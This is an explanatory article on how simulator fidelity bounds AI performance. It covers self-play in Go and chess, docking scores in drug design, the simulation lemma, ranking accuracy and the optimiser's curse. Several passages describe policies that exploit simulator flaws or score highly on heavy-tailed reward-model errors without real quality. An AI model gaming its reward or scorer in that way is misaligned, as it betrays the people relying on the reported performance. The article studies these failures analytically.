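# Simulator fidelity as a limit on superhuman AI performance

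## What would it mean for a simulator to limit an AI system?

In artificial intelligence, a simulator is a program that stands in for the real world by returning the result of an action or the quality of a design. Many of the AI systems that have outperformed the best humans learned in one. Some researchers think simulators help explain this success, and that AI gets ahead of people where good simulators exist and struggles where they do not. A good simulator in this sense has high fidelity, meaning that its results closely match reality.

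Go is at one extreme. A computer that applies the rules produces real Go, so a program can practise on exactly the game it will later play. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, described the method in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with AI*, a 2025 lecture at Cambridge. The first version of the program starts with only the rules and moves at random. It plays some 100,000 games against itself, and a second version learns from them to predict which moves are likely in a position and which side will win. The two versions then play 100 games against each other. If the second version wins about 55% of them, it replaces the first and generates the next, slightly better batch of games. After seventeen or eighteen rounds, within a day, the program is stronger than the world champion.

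Drug design has nothing comparable, because no computer can simulate the human body exactly, as it can the game of Go. Chemists use approximations such as docking, which estimates how well a molecule would fit in a pocket of a target protein. In *Generative Molecular Design with Steerable and Granular Synthesizability Control*, Guo, Sabanza-Gil and colleagues (2025) had a program generate about 225,000 molecules, with a good docking score against BRD4, a protein involved in cancer and inflammation, as one of its goals. They had first tested the score on a mixture of known binders and decoys. Binders were eleven times as common in the top-scoring 0.5% as in the mixture overall, so the score was informative. The team then made six of the generated molecules, and two bound to the protein, but weakly enough that the team presents them as starting points for further work. Even a strong binder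 would still have had to be tested in cells, animals and patients, none of which the docking program simulates.

### The basic terms

Both programs use reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training in which actions that earn more reward become more likely. A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and is usually a neural network. The method is attractive because a system can discover things no human has shown it. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that imitating human data is unlikely to take AI beyond human ability in many important fields. They also think that human judges put an "impenetrable ceiling" on a system, because judges will not reward strategies they underrate. David Silver, who led much of the work on AlphaGo, has since founded a company based on this view. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported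 in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*.

Jeen's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), points out that an agent typically needs billions of interactions to learn to solve a hard problem, which would take hundreds of years to collect in the physical world. A simulator removes this wait. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) defines a simulator as software in which actions have no real consequences. The programmer can therefore run many copies at once, return to an earlier state, or repeat an action to see what else might have followed. That definition suits games and robots, but drug design needs a wider one that also includes programs that only return a score for a finished design.

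Simulation can make learning easier as well as faster. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) compared three agents that each practiced for 10 million steps, one in simulation and two on set-ups that included real-world equipment. On a scale where random play scores 0 and human play scores 1, the simulated agent reached about 11 and the other two about 0.65 and 0.49. Each agent was tested in the environment it had trained in, so the scores don't measure how well the simulated agent would have performed outside simulation. They show how much harder the same learning becomes when real-world factors are involved, even with the same number of steps.

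One natural measure of a simulator's fidelity is how accurately it predicts what happens next. For reinforcement learning, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) instead uses how well policies trained in the simulator do in the real world. One simulator can be better than another on the first measure and worse on the second. For a system that searches for the best option, ranking the options correctly matters more than predicting their exact values. If a simulator overrates the strength of every alloy by a tenth, the system can still find the strongest one. With a simulator that has a much smaller average error but swaps the order of the two strongest alloys, it would choose the wrong one.

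Roboticists call the difference between the simulated and the real environment the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from the performance gap, which is the difference between how well a policy performs in simulation and in reality. The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large, if the policy tolerates the differences. The paper concludes that an exact copy of the world is neither achievable in practice nor required for success.

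Engineers often cannot measure the outcome they want, and optimise a cheap substitute, or proxy, as when a docking score stands in for medical benefit. Sometimes they can do better and use a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a finished answer is right without simulating how anyone reached it. Mathematics has verifiers in the form of proof checkers. DeepMind's AlphaProof started from around 100,000 formal proofs by humans and, as Silver and Sutton relate, went on to generate a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. There is hardly a reality gap here, since a formal proof that passes the check simply is a proof. (Jason Wei, an AI researcher, has made ease of checking the basis of what he calls verifier's law.)

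Calling a system "superhuman" also requires specifying which humans it is compared with and what tools they have. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold as superhuman in a single domain, while superintelligence means outperforming large groups of experts at virtually everything. It also notes that better tools make people more capable, so the human standard rises as tools improve. The claim about simulators concerns single tasks, so the fair comparison is with the best human experts at the same task under comparable conditions. For example, a drug-design program's win over chemists working with pencil and paper shows little if chemists normally have docking software too.

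### Practice, scoring and testing

Simulators do three different jobs, and an error does different damage in each.

In Go and in much of robotics, the policy trains in the simulator and learns any errors it contains. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of batteries. A real battery's voltage drops under load, which reduces the force a motor can deliver. Robot simulators rarely model this, so a policy may rely on force that the real robot does not have. Worse, a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting such inaccuracies.

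In molecular design the simulator mostly scores candidates, and the risk is that the search finds molecules that the simulator scores too highly. Heavy reliance on docking scores can favour molecules in poses with unrealistic geometry or overlapping atoms, according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Molecule Generation Models for De Novo Drug Design* (2026). Docking can also be too slow to use during training. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Generating Covalent Inhibitor Candidates* (2026), training required scores for tens of thousands of molecules at every iteration. The system therefore optimised scores from a neural network trained to approximate the docking program, which is itself an approximation of binding.

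Simulators can also test a finished system. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) uses cheap simulated trials to help estimate how a fixed robot policy will perform in the real world, where trials are slow, costly and sometimes dangerous. An inaccurate test doesn't make a policy worse, but it can lead engineers to choose the wrong one. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared several simulators as tests of robot policies. Swapping the object the robot handled changed the policies' scores without reversing their order, and the disagreements with real-world results came mainly from the simulators themselves.

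### Near-exact copies and rough sandboxes

Some simulators don't need high fidelity, and arguments about simulation often go wrong because people have different kinds in mind. In *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, Jiang (2025) describes once advising a collaborator to begin a project on wireless networks by building a simulator. The collaborator objected that modelling the reflections of the beams would be a huge research project in its own right. They took a while to notice that they were talking about different kinds of simulator.

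The collaborator meant what Jiang calls a "digital twin", a near-exact copy of the real system in which engineers train the final policy before deploying it. Jiang meant a "vibe simulator", a crude sandbox that captures the essential dynamics and lets engineers debug how they collect data, which algorithm they run on it, and how they evaluate the result. They then discard the sandbox policy and use the tested procedure to train the real one on real data. The sandbox therefore has to reproduce the real system's constraints. If the real policy will have only logs of past behaviour to learn from, the sandbox policy must also learn only from logs, whereas a digital twin is meant to avoid such constraints.

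Vandergrift and colleagues make a related distinction between solving a simulator for its own sake and using it to learn how an algorithm would behave in deployment, and they show how easily researchers shift from one to the other. For instance, an algorithm called PQN learns quickly by running up to 1,024 copies of its environment, but a real data centre can't be copied this way.

A simulator's fidelity can directly limit performance only when the policy or chosen design comes from the simulator. Users of a crude sandbox spend some extra time debugging, and after that they are limited by how much real data they can get. Jiang thinks near-exact simulators are often infeasible for problems that involve complex physical processes or human psychology and biology. He works on such problems and says success there is "the scarcest". This is one practitioner's impression, and he gives no count,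 but it is what we would expect if good simulators matter.

### Hassabis's three conditions

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) listed three conditions that make a problem suitable for AI. The problem should have a combinatorial search space too large to check one possibility at a time, a clear objective function to maximize or minimize, and "either lots of data and/or an accurate and efficient simulator". Go meets all three, with about 10^170 possible positions, an unambiguous winner and a perfect simulator.

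The "and/or" matters because Hassabis won the prize for work that relied on data rather than a simulator. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. An average protein could in principle take some 10^300 shapes, and AlphaFold learned to choose among them from about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over decades. DeepMind also built some evolutionary and physical constraints into the network. *From AGI to ASI* lists AlphaFold among the systems that are superhuman in one domain, so the best-known list of conditions for success already includes a way to reach superhuman performance without a simulator.

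Hassabis has since loosened the condition a little further. In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, he asks for enough data to learn a model of the search space, or an "available or learnable" simulator that can generate more data, and ideally both. "Learnable" reflects his conjecture in the Nobel lecture that a classical learning algorithm can efficiently model any pattern in nature. If he is right, a missing simulator is a temporary obstacle wherever someone can collect the measurements to train one. Jeen is much less hopeful about learned simulators. He expects them to be approximately right at best and badly wrong outside their training data, where a system searching for something new will tend to go.

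### Three versions of the claim

The claim that simulators limit AI may mean any of three things. The strong version is that no system exceeds the best humans at a task without an accurate simulator of that task. Jeen comes close to this when he writes that behind each successful application of reinforcement learning "is a perfect simulator", with examples that include video games, matrix multiplication and the control of fusion plasma. But he is writing only about reinforcement learning, and by "perfect" he means that the simulated data are in practice indistinguishable from real data.

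A single counterexample would refute the strong version of the claim, and AlphaFold looks like one. A defender could reply that AlphaFold is itself a simulator, as Jeen's own list of learned simulators suggests. But measurements would then have been enough to build a superhuman system without an accurate simulator to start from, which is what the strong version denies. The claim also becomes impossible to refute if a simulator is declared accurate enough only after the system succeeds. Fidelity has to be established independently, by comparing the simulator with real measurements.

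In the middle version, fidelity determines how far and how fast AI systems get ahead of humans. A flawed simulator may still take a system past human experts, but it sets a ceiling on real performance that more training or search in the same simulator cannot raise. Mathematical bounds on the performance lost to simulator error give this version some support. If it is right, a better simulator will raise the ceiling, and AI will overtake humans earlier in fields with faithful simulators. Ding and Wang (2026) make a comparative claim of this type in *Grounded Scaling*, predicting that real commercial environments with reliable, independently checkable outcomes will beat pure simulation on measures such as how much a system learns from each sample. They also list results that would lead them to retract the claim. Both work for Alibaba, which runs such environments.

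On the weak version, fidelity is one input among several, alongside data, computing power, algorithms and a clear objective. Hassabis's list reads most naturally this way, with the simulator as half of one condition. Silver and Sutton also give the weak version some support. They grant that agents trained in simulation "did not leap the gap" to reality, but they describe that gap as one between closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward and open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards. A more faithful physics engine would do little to close that gap.

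The middle and weak versions are hard to tell apart in the famous cases. Go has an exact simulator, an undisputed winner and unlimited practice games, so AlphaGo's success fits every version equally well. Better evidence comes from tasks that have some of these advantages but not others, such as proving theorems with a checker that gives a definite verdict when there is no physical world to simulate, or training a robot with unlimited practice in slightly wrong physics. The most direct test is to leave a flawed simulator unchanged and add more computing power or a better algorithm. If real performance keeps climbing well past the human level, the simulator was not limiting the system.

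## How much performance does an inaccurate simulator cost in theory?

Most of the theory on this question starts from the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They were designing an algorithm that explores an unknown environment and builds a model of it, and they needed to know how accurate the model had to be before the algorithm could plan with it. They showed that if the model gets every reward and transition probability nearly right, any policy earns nearly the same total reward in the model as in the environment. The accuracy this requires rises only polynomially with the length of the task. Researchers now tend to use a simpler version of the lemma, for which Lobel and Parr (2024) give a short proof in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

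### The simulation lemma

The lemma models a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent chooses an action, receives a reward between 0 and R_max, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy's value V is its average total discounted reward. V can't exceed R_max/(1−γ), because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 this sum is 100, and the agent in effect looks about a hundred steps ahead.

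The simulator is a second process with the same states and actions as the real one but slightly wrong rewards and transition probabilities. Let ε_R be its largest error in expected reward and ε_P its largest error in transition probabilities, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of each next state. This sum counts misplaced probability twice, once for the state that loses it and once for the state that gains it, so an ε_P of 0.01 means that at most half a percent of the probability is in the wrong place.

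Now run one fixed policy in both processes. Its value is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, so V = R + γPV in reality and V̂ = R̂ + γP̂V̂ in the simulator, where P and P̂ stand for averaging over the real and simulated next states. Subtracting one equation from the other, and adding and subtracting γP̂V, gives

V − V̂ = (R − R̂) + γ(P − P̂)V + γP̂(V − V̂).

The reward term, R − R̂, is at most ε_R. The last term is the gap between the two values one step later, so it is at most γΔ, where Δ is the largest gap at any state. The middle term is the cost of expecting the wrong next state. Moving probability from one state to another matters only as far as their values differ, so we can measure V from the midpoint of its range, and it is never further from there than R_max/(2(1−γ)). The middle term is therefore at most γ·ε_P·R_max/(2(1−γ)). Putting the pieces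 together,

Δ ≤ ε_R + γ·ε_P·R_max/(2(1−γ)) + γΔ,

and solving for Δ gives the lemma:

Δ ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γ·ε_P·R_max/(2(1−γ)²).

This bounds the performance gap of a single policy. But an agent that trains in the simulator adopts whichever policy scores best there. The simulator may undervalue the truly best policy by up to Δ and overvalue the adopted one by up to Δ. Since the adopted policy scores at least as well in simulation as the truly best one, its real value is at most 2Δ below the optimum.

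Suppose γ = 0.99, rewards are between 0 and 1, there is no reward error, and ε_P = 0.01, which means the simulator misplaces half a percent of the probability at each step. The bound on Δ is then 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.0001) = 49.5, while the largest possible total discounted reward is 100. The bound for the adopted policy is twice as large, 99, which is almost no guarantee.

This bound is loose partly because its proof adds the same amount of divergence at every step, even after the simulated run has already diverged. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and simulated distributions over states still overlap. In this example, at least 99.5% of the overlap survives each step, so at least about 61% remains after a hundred steps. This gives a tighter bound, Δ ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_P/2)) for rewards between 0 and 1. It lowers the bound on Δ from 49.5 to 33.1, and the bound on the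 adopted policy's loss from 99 to 66.2. They also construct a case that reaches the bound on Δ exactly, so that bound cannot be improved.

Most of the damage comes from the length of the task, as the two bounds show for the same ε_P of 0.01:

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible total | Classic bound on Δ | Improved bound on Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
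| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

An agent that looks about ten steps ahead can lose at most a few percent of the possible total to this simulator. At a thousand steps, the classic bound is five times the possible total, so it guarantees nothing. Long tasks also make it harder to learn a simulator from data. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, a coarse analysis in Zhang's *Lecture 2b* (2025) shows that a number of real samples proportional to the fourth power of the task's length is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. Errors do not compound in a design problem with a single decision, where γ = 0 and only the error in the score remains.

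### A bound on the loss is not a ceiling

The 99 is the largest loss in performance that simulator errors of this size could cause on any task, if the errors fell in the worst possible places. The lemma therefore guarantees a minimum level of real performance. Establishing an upper limit would require a proof that the loss is at least some amount.

Lobel and Parr's worst case illustrates the difference. It amounts to a machine that pays 1 at every step forever, but that has a 0.5% chance per step of breaking permanently in the simulator. Its discounted value is 100 in reality and 66.9 in the simulator. This error is the largest possible, but it doesn't reduce the agent's performance because the agent has no choices to make.

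Suppose the agent can also choose a fragile machine, which gives the same reward of 1 per step but has a 0.9% chance of breaking at each step. Its true value is about 53. If the simulator sets the chance of breaking at 0.5% for the reliable machine and 0.4% for the fragile one, the transition error is 0.01 for both, as before. The simulated values are about 67 and 72, so the agent chooses the fragile machine and loses 47 points. More training in the same simulator can't improve on 53, because the agent has already found the simulator's best policy. If the simulator instead errs in the same direction on both machines, setting their chances of breaking at 0.5% and 1.4%, the errors are just as large, but the simulated values are about 67 and 42. The agent then chooses the reliable machine and loses nothing.

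So whether there is a ceiling, and how low it is, depends on where the simulator's errors occur as well as how large they are. For tasks of fixed length, Zhang gives an exact formula for the performance gap rather than a bound. The gap is the sum over steps of the simulator's errors in the expected value of the next state, averaged over the states the policy visits. Errors in states the policy never visits don't contribute, nor do errors that swap one state for another equally good one, and errors in opposite directions can cancel.

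For two further reasons, the bound is not a limit on AI performance. First, the lemma measures the loss against the best possible policy, whereas superhuman performance only requires beating the best people. A policy that falls 47 points short of the optimum is still superhuman if the best human experts fall 60 points short. Second, the lemma is about agents that deploy the simulator's best policy unchanged. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) studies agents that also learn from real experience, in environments whose dynamics depend on a limited number of underlying features. In that setting, even where direct transfer fails, an agent can learn in the simulator how to explore. The amount of real data it needs then grows polynomially, an exponential improvement over both direct transfer and learning without a simulator.

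### Ranking and prediction

As with the overrated alloys, correct ranking matters more than accurate prediction. The simulator that was off by 33 points on one machine and 11 on the other did no harm because it still ranked them correctly. But the ranking has to be correct for the total reward, not just for the reward at each step. If a simulator adds the same bonus to the reward of every step, policies that keep the task going longer gain more in total, which can change the ranking.

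Dann, Mansour and Mohri, in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, order four notions of simulator fidelity from strongest to weakest. The strongest requires whole trajectories to have nearly the same probabilities in the simulator as in reality, for every policy. The second requires the outcomes of single steps to match, and the third requires the value of every policy to match. The weakest requires only that the best achievable value be the same. They consider this last notion far too weak, since two environments can share a best value while entirely different policies achieve it. They illustrate the difference between the notions with a room where a television shows static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts trajectories badly but gives every policy its correct value, so it is perfect for choosing a policy. Keeping policies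 in the right order is less demanding than matching their values, since a simulator that halves every value still keeps the order.

Older work on value equivalence made a similar argument about the models that agents learn for themselves. When an agent plans, it adds the expected immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent if this calculation gives the same result in both, for a given set of policies and a given set of ways to assign values to states. As these sets grow, fewer models are value equivalent to the real environment, until only a perfect model is left.

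*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model does not have to be perfectly accurate to identify the best policy. Most ways of assigning values to states do not match what any policy would really earn, so the paper ignores them and requires only that the model give each policy its true value. Many different models meet this requirement even when it covers all policies. The best policy in any of them is also the best in the real environment, although the models may ignore much of what happens there. The result can fail if the requirement leaves out even one policy, when that policy is the only optimal one.

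Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much performance an agent will lose. Dann and colleagues point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average but fail on one crucial transition, which a policy can then learn to visit repeatedly. They propose training simulators to minimise the largest gap between real and simulated value that any policy can produce. In tests on five control problems, their method cut the error in the most sensitive regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2, but it increased the average error on one of them, a pendulum.

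In a separate test, they trained policies only in learned simulators. Their method produced policies that came close to the best achievable performance in all four tasks. Policies trained in simulators built for predictive accuracy, using data from an ordinary reward-seeking agent, achieved little in three of them. The "real" environment in these tests was a standard physics engine, so the results don't show how well the method works on physical hardware.

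A simulator can rank finished robot policies correctly even when it predicts their success rates poorly. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) tested two policies on a real robot and in a reconstruction of the same scenes. The simulated success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average, yet the better policy had the higher simulated rate in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the real success rates were 40% and 35% and the simulated ones were 37.5% and 73.75%, so an engineer who trusted the simulator would have chosen a policy that was five points worse on the real robot. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* describes a measure called the mean maximum rank violation, which, unlike a rank correlation, weights each misordering by the difference in real performance between the two policies.

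*PrimeSim* (2026) found a more worrying kind of error when it evaluated eight robot policies in two world models, which are simulators learned from data, with a conventional simulator standing in for reality. One world model ranked all eight correctly. The other's scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the conventional simulator's, but it underrated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 points, and an engineer choosing a policy cares most about the strongest ones.

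In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) calculates the largest loss possible at a given correlation r when an engineer picks the top-scoring of K policies. The correlation guarantees anything about the loss only if 1 − r² is less than 2.92/K. A correlation of 0.96 meets this condition for at most 37 policies. With 100 policies, r would have to exceed 0.985.

A simulator can rank policies correctly on every task and still favour the worst one overall. Suppose policy A really beats policy B by 90% to 10% at stacking and loses by 50% to 60% at pouring. A simulator that gives 50% to 40% for stacking and 10% to 90% for pouring ranks them correctly on both tasks but puts B ahead on average, when A is really ahead.

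These are again worst cases, and Viola says explicitly that they aren't probabilities. If the evaluator's errors are random and normally distributed, the expected loss shrinks at least as fast as the square of the size of the errors, because small errors only lead to wrong choices between options that are nearly as good as each other.

### Searching with an imperfect score

For a program that scores a large number of candidates and keeps the best, we can calculate the typical result instead of the worst one. Suppose that across the candidates, scores and true values are jointly normal with correlation ρ, so that a plot of one against the other is an elliptical cloud. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true values, and measure everything from the average candidate. A candidate whose score is z standard deviations above average then has an expected true value of ρ·σ·z. The best of N independent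 scores is on average E[max of N] standard deviations above the mean, where E[max of N] is the expected largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. So the expected true value of the best-scoring candidate is

ρ · σ · E[max of N].

The last three columns of the table give the result in units of σ.

| Candidates N | E[max of N] | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.26 |
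| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 2.92 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 2.31 | 3.47 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 2.92 | 4.38 |

The expected gain is proportional to the correlation ρ between the simulator's score and the real outcome, but it grows only roughly with the square root of the logarithm of N, the number of candidates. A score with ρ = 0.6 and a hundred candidates gives 1.50σ, slightly better than the 1.46σ from a score with ρ = 0.3 and a million candidates. Here, doubling the correlation helps slightly more than searching ten thousand times as many candidates. Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley have made a related argument about drug discovery. Engineers can measure the correlation wherever they have real outcomes to compare with the scores, as they do for some of the proxies used in chip placement.

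Suppose an expert whose judgement has a correlation of 0.6 with the truth considers a hundred designs, and a program whose simulator has a correlation of 0.3 screens a million. By the formula, the expert comes out just ahead, and the program would catch up at a little over two million designs. So a program with a poor simulator can still overtake an expert if it can screen enough designs. This model has no strict ceiling, since the gain keeps growing with N, but the number of designs needed soon becomes impractical. Reaching 3σ takes about two million designs with ρ = 0.6 and about 10^23 with ρ = 0.3. This practical ceiling fits the middle version of the claim, in which fidelity determines how far and how fast AI gets ahead.

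The winning candidate will usually be worse than its score. Suppose three designs are all truly worth zero, and an engineer estimates the value of each with an unbiased, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the engineer should expect the chosen design to fall 0.85 short of its estimate, even though each estimate is unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimiser's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. The shortfall shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart, and this pattern still held when Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in the paper's simulations.

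When a large search uses a weak score, the winner's score can far exceed its true value. Suppose the score is the true value plus an independent error, σ is the standard deviation of the true values, and ρ is the correlation between score and true value. The winner's score then averages σ·E[max of N]/ρ, while its true value averages ρ·σ·E[max of N]. With ρ = 0.6 and a hundred candidates, the winner's score averages 4.2σ and its true value 1.5σ. With ρ = 0.3 and a million candidates, the averages are 16.2σ and 1.46σ.

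The standard Bayesian correction shrinks every score towards the average, here by multiplying its distance from the average by ρ². If all the scores are equally noisy, this corrects the forecast but doesn't change which candidate is chosen, because the order stays the same. If some scores are noisier than others, the correction should shrink those more, and a different candidate may win. The gap between simulated and real performance widens with more search even while real performance improves, so a wide gap doesn't prove that a system has reached a ceiling.

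### When harder search makes things worse

The results so far from the selection formula depend on the errors being normally distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the effect of selection can depend on how common extreme errors are. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good guide once it is optimised hard. In the paper's model, each candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error, and only candidates scoring above a threshold are kept. If large errors are rare enough (a "light-tailed" error, of which the normal distribution is an example) and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the candidates kept grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed, so that extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, their average true value falls back to the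 average for all candidates.

A very high score can come from very high quality or from a very large error, and the top-scoring candidates mostly have whichever is more common. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. Quality exceeds 10 in fewer than one in 10^22 candidates, while the error exceeds 10 in one in a thousand. Almost every candidate that scores well above 10 therefore has ordinary quality and a large error. Yet the correlation between score and quality is 0.76, which looks high. The table compares the average true quality of the selected candidates, in standard deviations, under this error and under a normally distributed error that gives the same correlation.

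| Share of candidates kept | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Top 1% | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Top one in a million | 3.7 | 0.03 |

With the heavy-tailed error, stricter selection improves real quality until it keeps roughly the top tenth of candidates. Real quality peaks there at about 1.3 standard deviations and then falls, so using more computing power to select more strictly makes the result worse. An engineer who measured the correlation on ordinary candidates would not detect this limit.

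Whether the errors of real simulators are heavy-tailed is an empirical question. There is some reason for concern. Aljalbout and colleagues note that the flaws policies exploit include corner cases of the software, and an error that is negligible almost everywhere but huge in a few cases is what a heavy tail looks like. Kwa and colleagues studied a different kind of scorer, the reward models that companies train on human judgements and then use to train chatbots. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 chatbot responses, and also searched for text with extreme scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case, which suggests that the reward models' errors are light-tailed too.

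They don't consider the matter settled, because the theorems on selection require errors to be independent of true quality, and the errors probably are not. Future scorers may also behave differently. They also show that a common safeguard can fail. Developers often penalise a policy for moving far from the starting policy, hoping to keep it where the scorer is reliable. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy, and are no more useful than it was. Capping the score, or using one with light tails, prevents this.

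## Are AI systems superhuman wherever the simulator is exact?

If a simulator is exact, both error terms in the simulation lemma are zero, so the best policy in the simulator is also the best in reality. The lemma does not guarantee that training will find that policy. Games have exact simulators, so results in games show how often training finds it.

### How self-play works

In self-play, a program learns by playing against itself. The standard example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017). DeepMind gave the same algorithm the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but no human games to learn from. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for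 a certain win. The network's parameters start out random, so both outputs are uninformative at first.

To choose a move, the program searches ahead. It follows one line of play after another from the current position, preferring moves that it has tried less often, that the network considers likely, and that have led to promising positions. It then counts how often it tried each first move and turns the counts into a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than p, because the search has looked at what happens next. The program plays both sides in this way to the end of the game, and the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

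(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term moves the estimate v towards the actual result, and the second moves p towards the probabilities the search produced. The third keeps the parameters small, and c sets its weight. A better network improves the next search, which then gives the network better training examples. The simulator uses the rules to determine the position after each move in the search and the winner at the end of the game, so if the rules were slightly wrong, the program would become very good at a slightly different game.

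AlphaZero continually updates one network instead of using the contest between old and new versions that Hassabis described. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew the other 72. It beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with two draws, and an earlier DeepMind Go program by 60 games to 40. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, so it made up for a much smaller search by choosing better which positions to examine.

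A network's skill can be limited to the game it has practised. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, for example, that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### The record against people

AlphaZero played other programs, which in chess had been stronger than people for twenty years. The table lists the main results against human players.

| Game | Year | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
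| Chess | 1997 | Deep Blue | Beat world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| Go | 2016 | AlphaGo | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| Go | 2017 | AlphaGo | Beat Ke Jie 3–0 |
| Six-player poker | 2019 | Pluribus | Won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands against professionals, over 10,000 hands |
| StarCraft II | 2019 | AlphaStar | Ranked above 99.8% of active players |
| Gran Turismo | 2021 | GT Sophy | Beat a team of four top drivers 104–52 on points |
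| Stratego | 2025 | Ataraxos | 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws against Pim Niemeijer |
| Generals.io | 2026 | Self-play agent | Beat the two strongest players 189–67 and 32–18 |

(A big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets in a hand of poker.)

StarCraft II, a fast strategy game, is an exception. DeepMind could train AlphaStar in the real game and also used records of human games. AlphaStar reached the top league but did not establish that it was better than the best professionals, so the result falls short of superhuman.

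Gran Turismo is a driving simulator, so Sony's program trained and competed in the same environment, unlike drone-racing and table-tennis robots. In July 2021 the program lost the team contest to the human drivers by 86 points to 70. Three months later, after more development in the same simulator, it won by 104 to 52.

Stratego is a better test of whether exactness is enough. Each player in this board game hides the identities of 40 pieces, which allows more than 10^33 arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. DeepMind's program DeepNash ranked third among players on the Gravon internet platform, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), after a research effort that cost millions of dollars. People remained ahead until Ataraxos, which cost a few thousand dollars to train. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*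 (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-week test of Ataraxos against Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. He was paid extra for each win or draw and could study the program between games, while it could not adapt to him. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

The rules of Stratego had not changed since DeepNash, so Ataraxos's improvement came from its training methods, search and simulator. When players hide information, self-play tends to cycle, with each strategy replaced by one that beats it. Ataraxos reduces this cycling with a penalty that starts strong and weakens over training, and it shrinks its learning steps to match. A second network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, which lets the program search ahead under many plausible guesses. The team also wrote a simulator that performs millions of updates a second.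 They conclude that AI is now practical for many strategic problems where people can build "fast, accurate simulators". Speed matters because learning by trial and error takes many attempts.

The same method is becoming routine. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for this online war game in seven days on four graphics processors, using a simulator that runs at over 40 million frames a second on one of them. The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder.

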